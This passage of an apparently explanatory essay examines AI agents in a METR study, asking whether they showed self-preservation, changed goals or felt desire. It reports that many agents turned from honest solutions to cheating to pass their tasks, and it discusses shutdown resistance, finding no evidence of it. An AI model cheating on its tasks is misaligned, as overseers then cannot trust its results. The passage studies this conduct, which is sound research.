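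These volunteers were mostly agents that had little time left or thought they had already ruined their chance of passing. One of them, which still had a very large budget, reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, an agent that still expected to pass planned a risky experiment, estimated that the danger to its own result outweighed the benefit, and deleted the experiment minutes before it finished. Both decisions make sense if an agent keeps running only because that helps it to pass. They would be odd for an agent with a self-maintenance goal, which would still have a reason to keep running after losing its chance of passing.

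Some agents saved copies of their notes in case their systems reset, and passed their work on when their time was running out. This is the closest they came to pursuing a goal of staying in operation, but they were preserving the work, which another agent could finish. Staying in operation isn't among the seven motives in METR's table.

A commenter on Boudry's newsletter concludes that the Hugging Face agent had no stake in its continued existence, noting that there is no evidence that it resisted shutdown. The conclusion is plausible, but the lack of resistance is weak evidence for it. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR thinks an outside process probably ended them without warning, which would have given them no chance to resist.

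The evidence doesn't show a revised goal either. Many agents began by looking for honest solutions and later turned to cheating, but if their goal was always to pass, only their method changed. The agents that gave up their runs ended up working entirely for others, but this would count as a revised goal only if an agent abandoned its own task while it still thought it could succeed. METR found that agents generally preferred work that also helped with their own tasks, so helping others doesn't seem to have replaced the original goal.

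It is unclear whether the agents felt desire, though they sounded excited. When one found the message board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Rao points out that such language shows only that the system represented the discovery in the way people write about exciting ones, not that it felt excitement. A model trained on human writing would probably have produced much the same words whether or not it felt anything.
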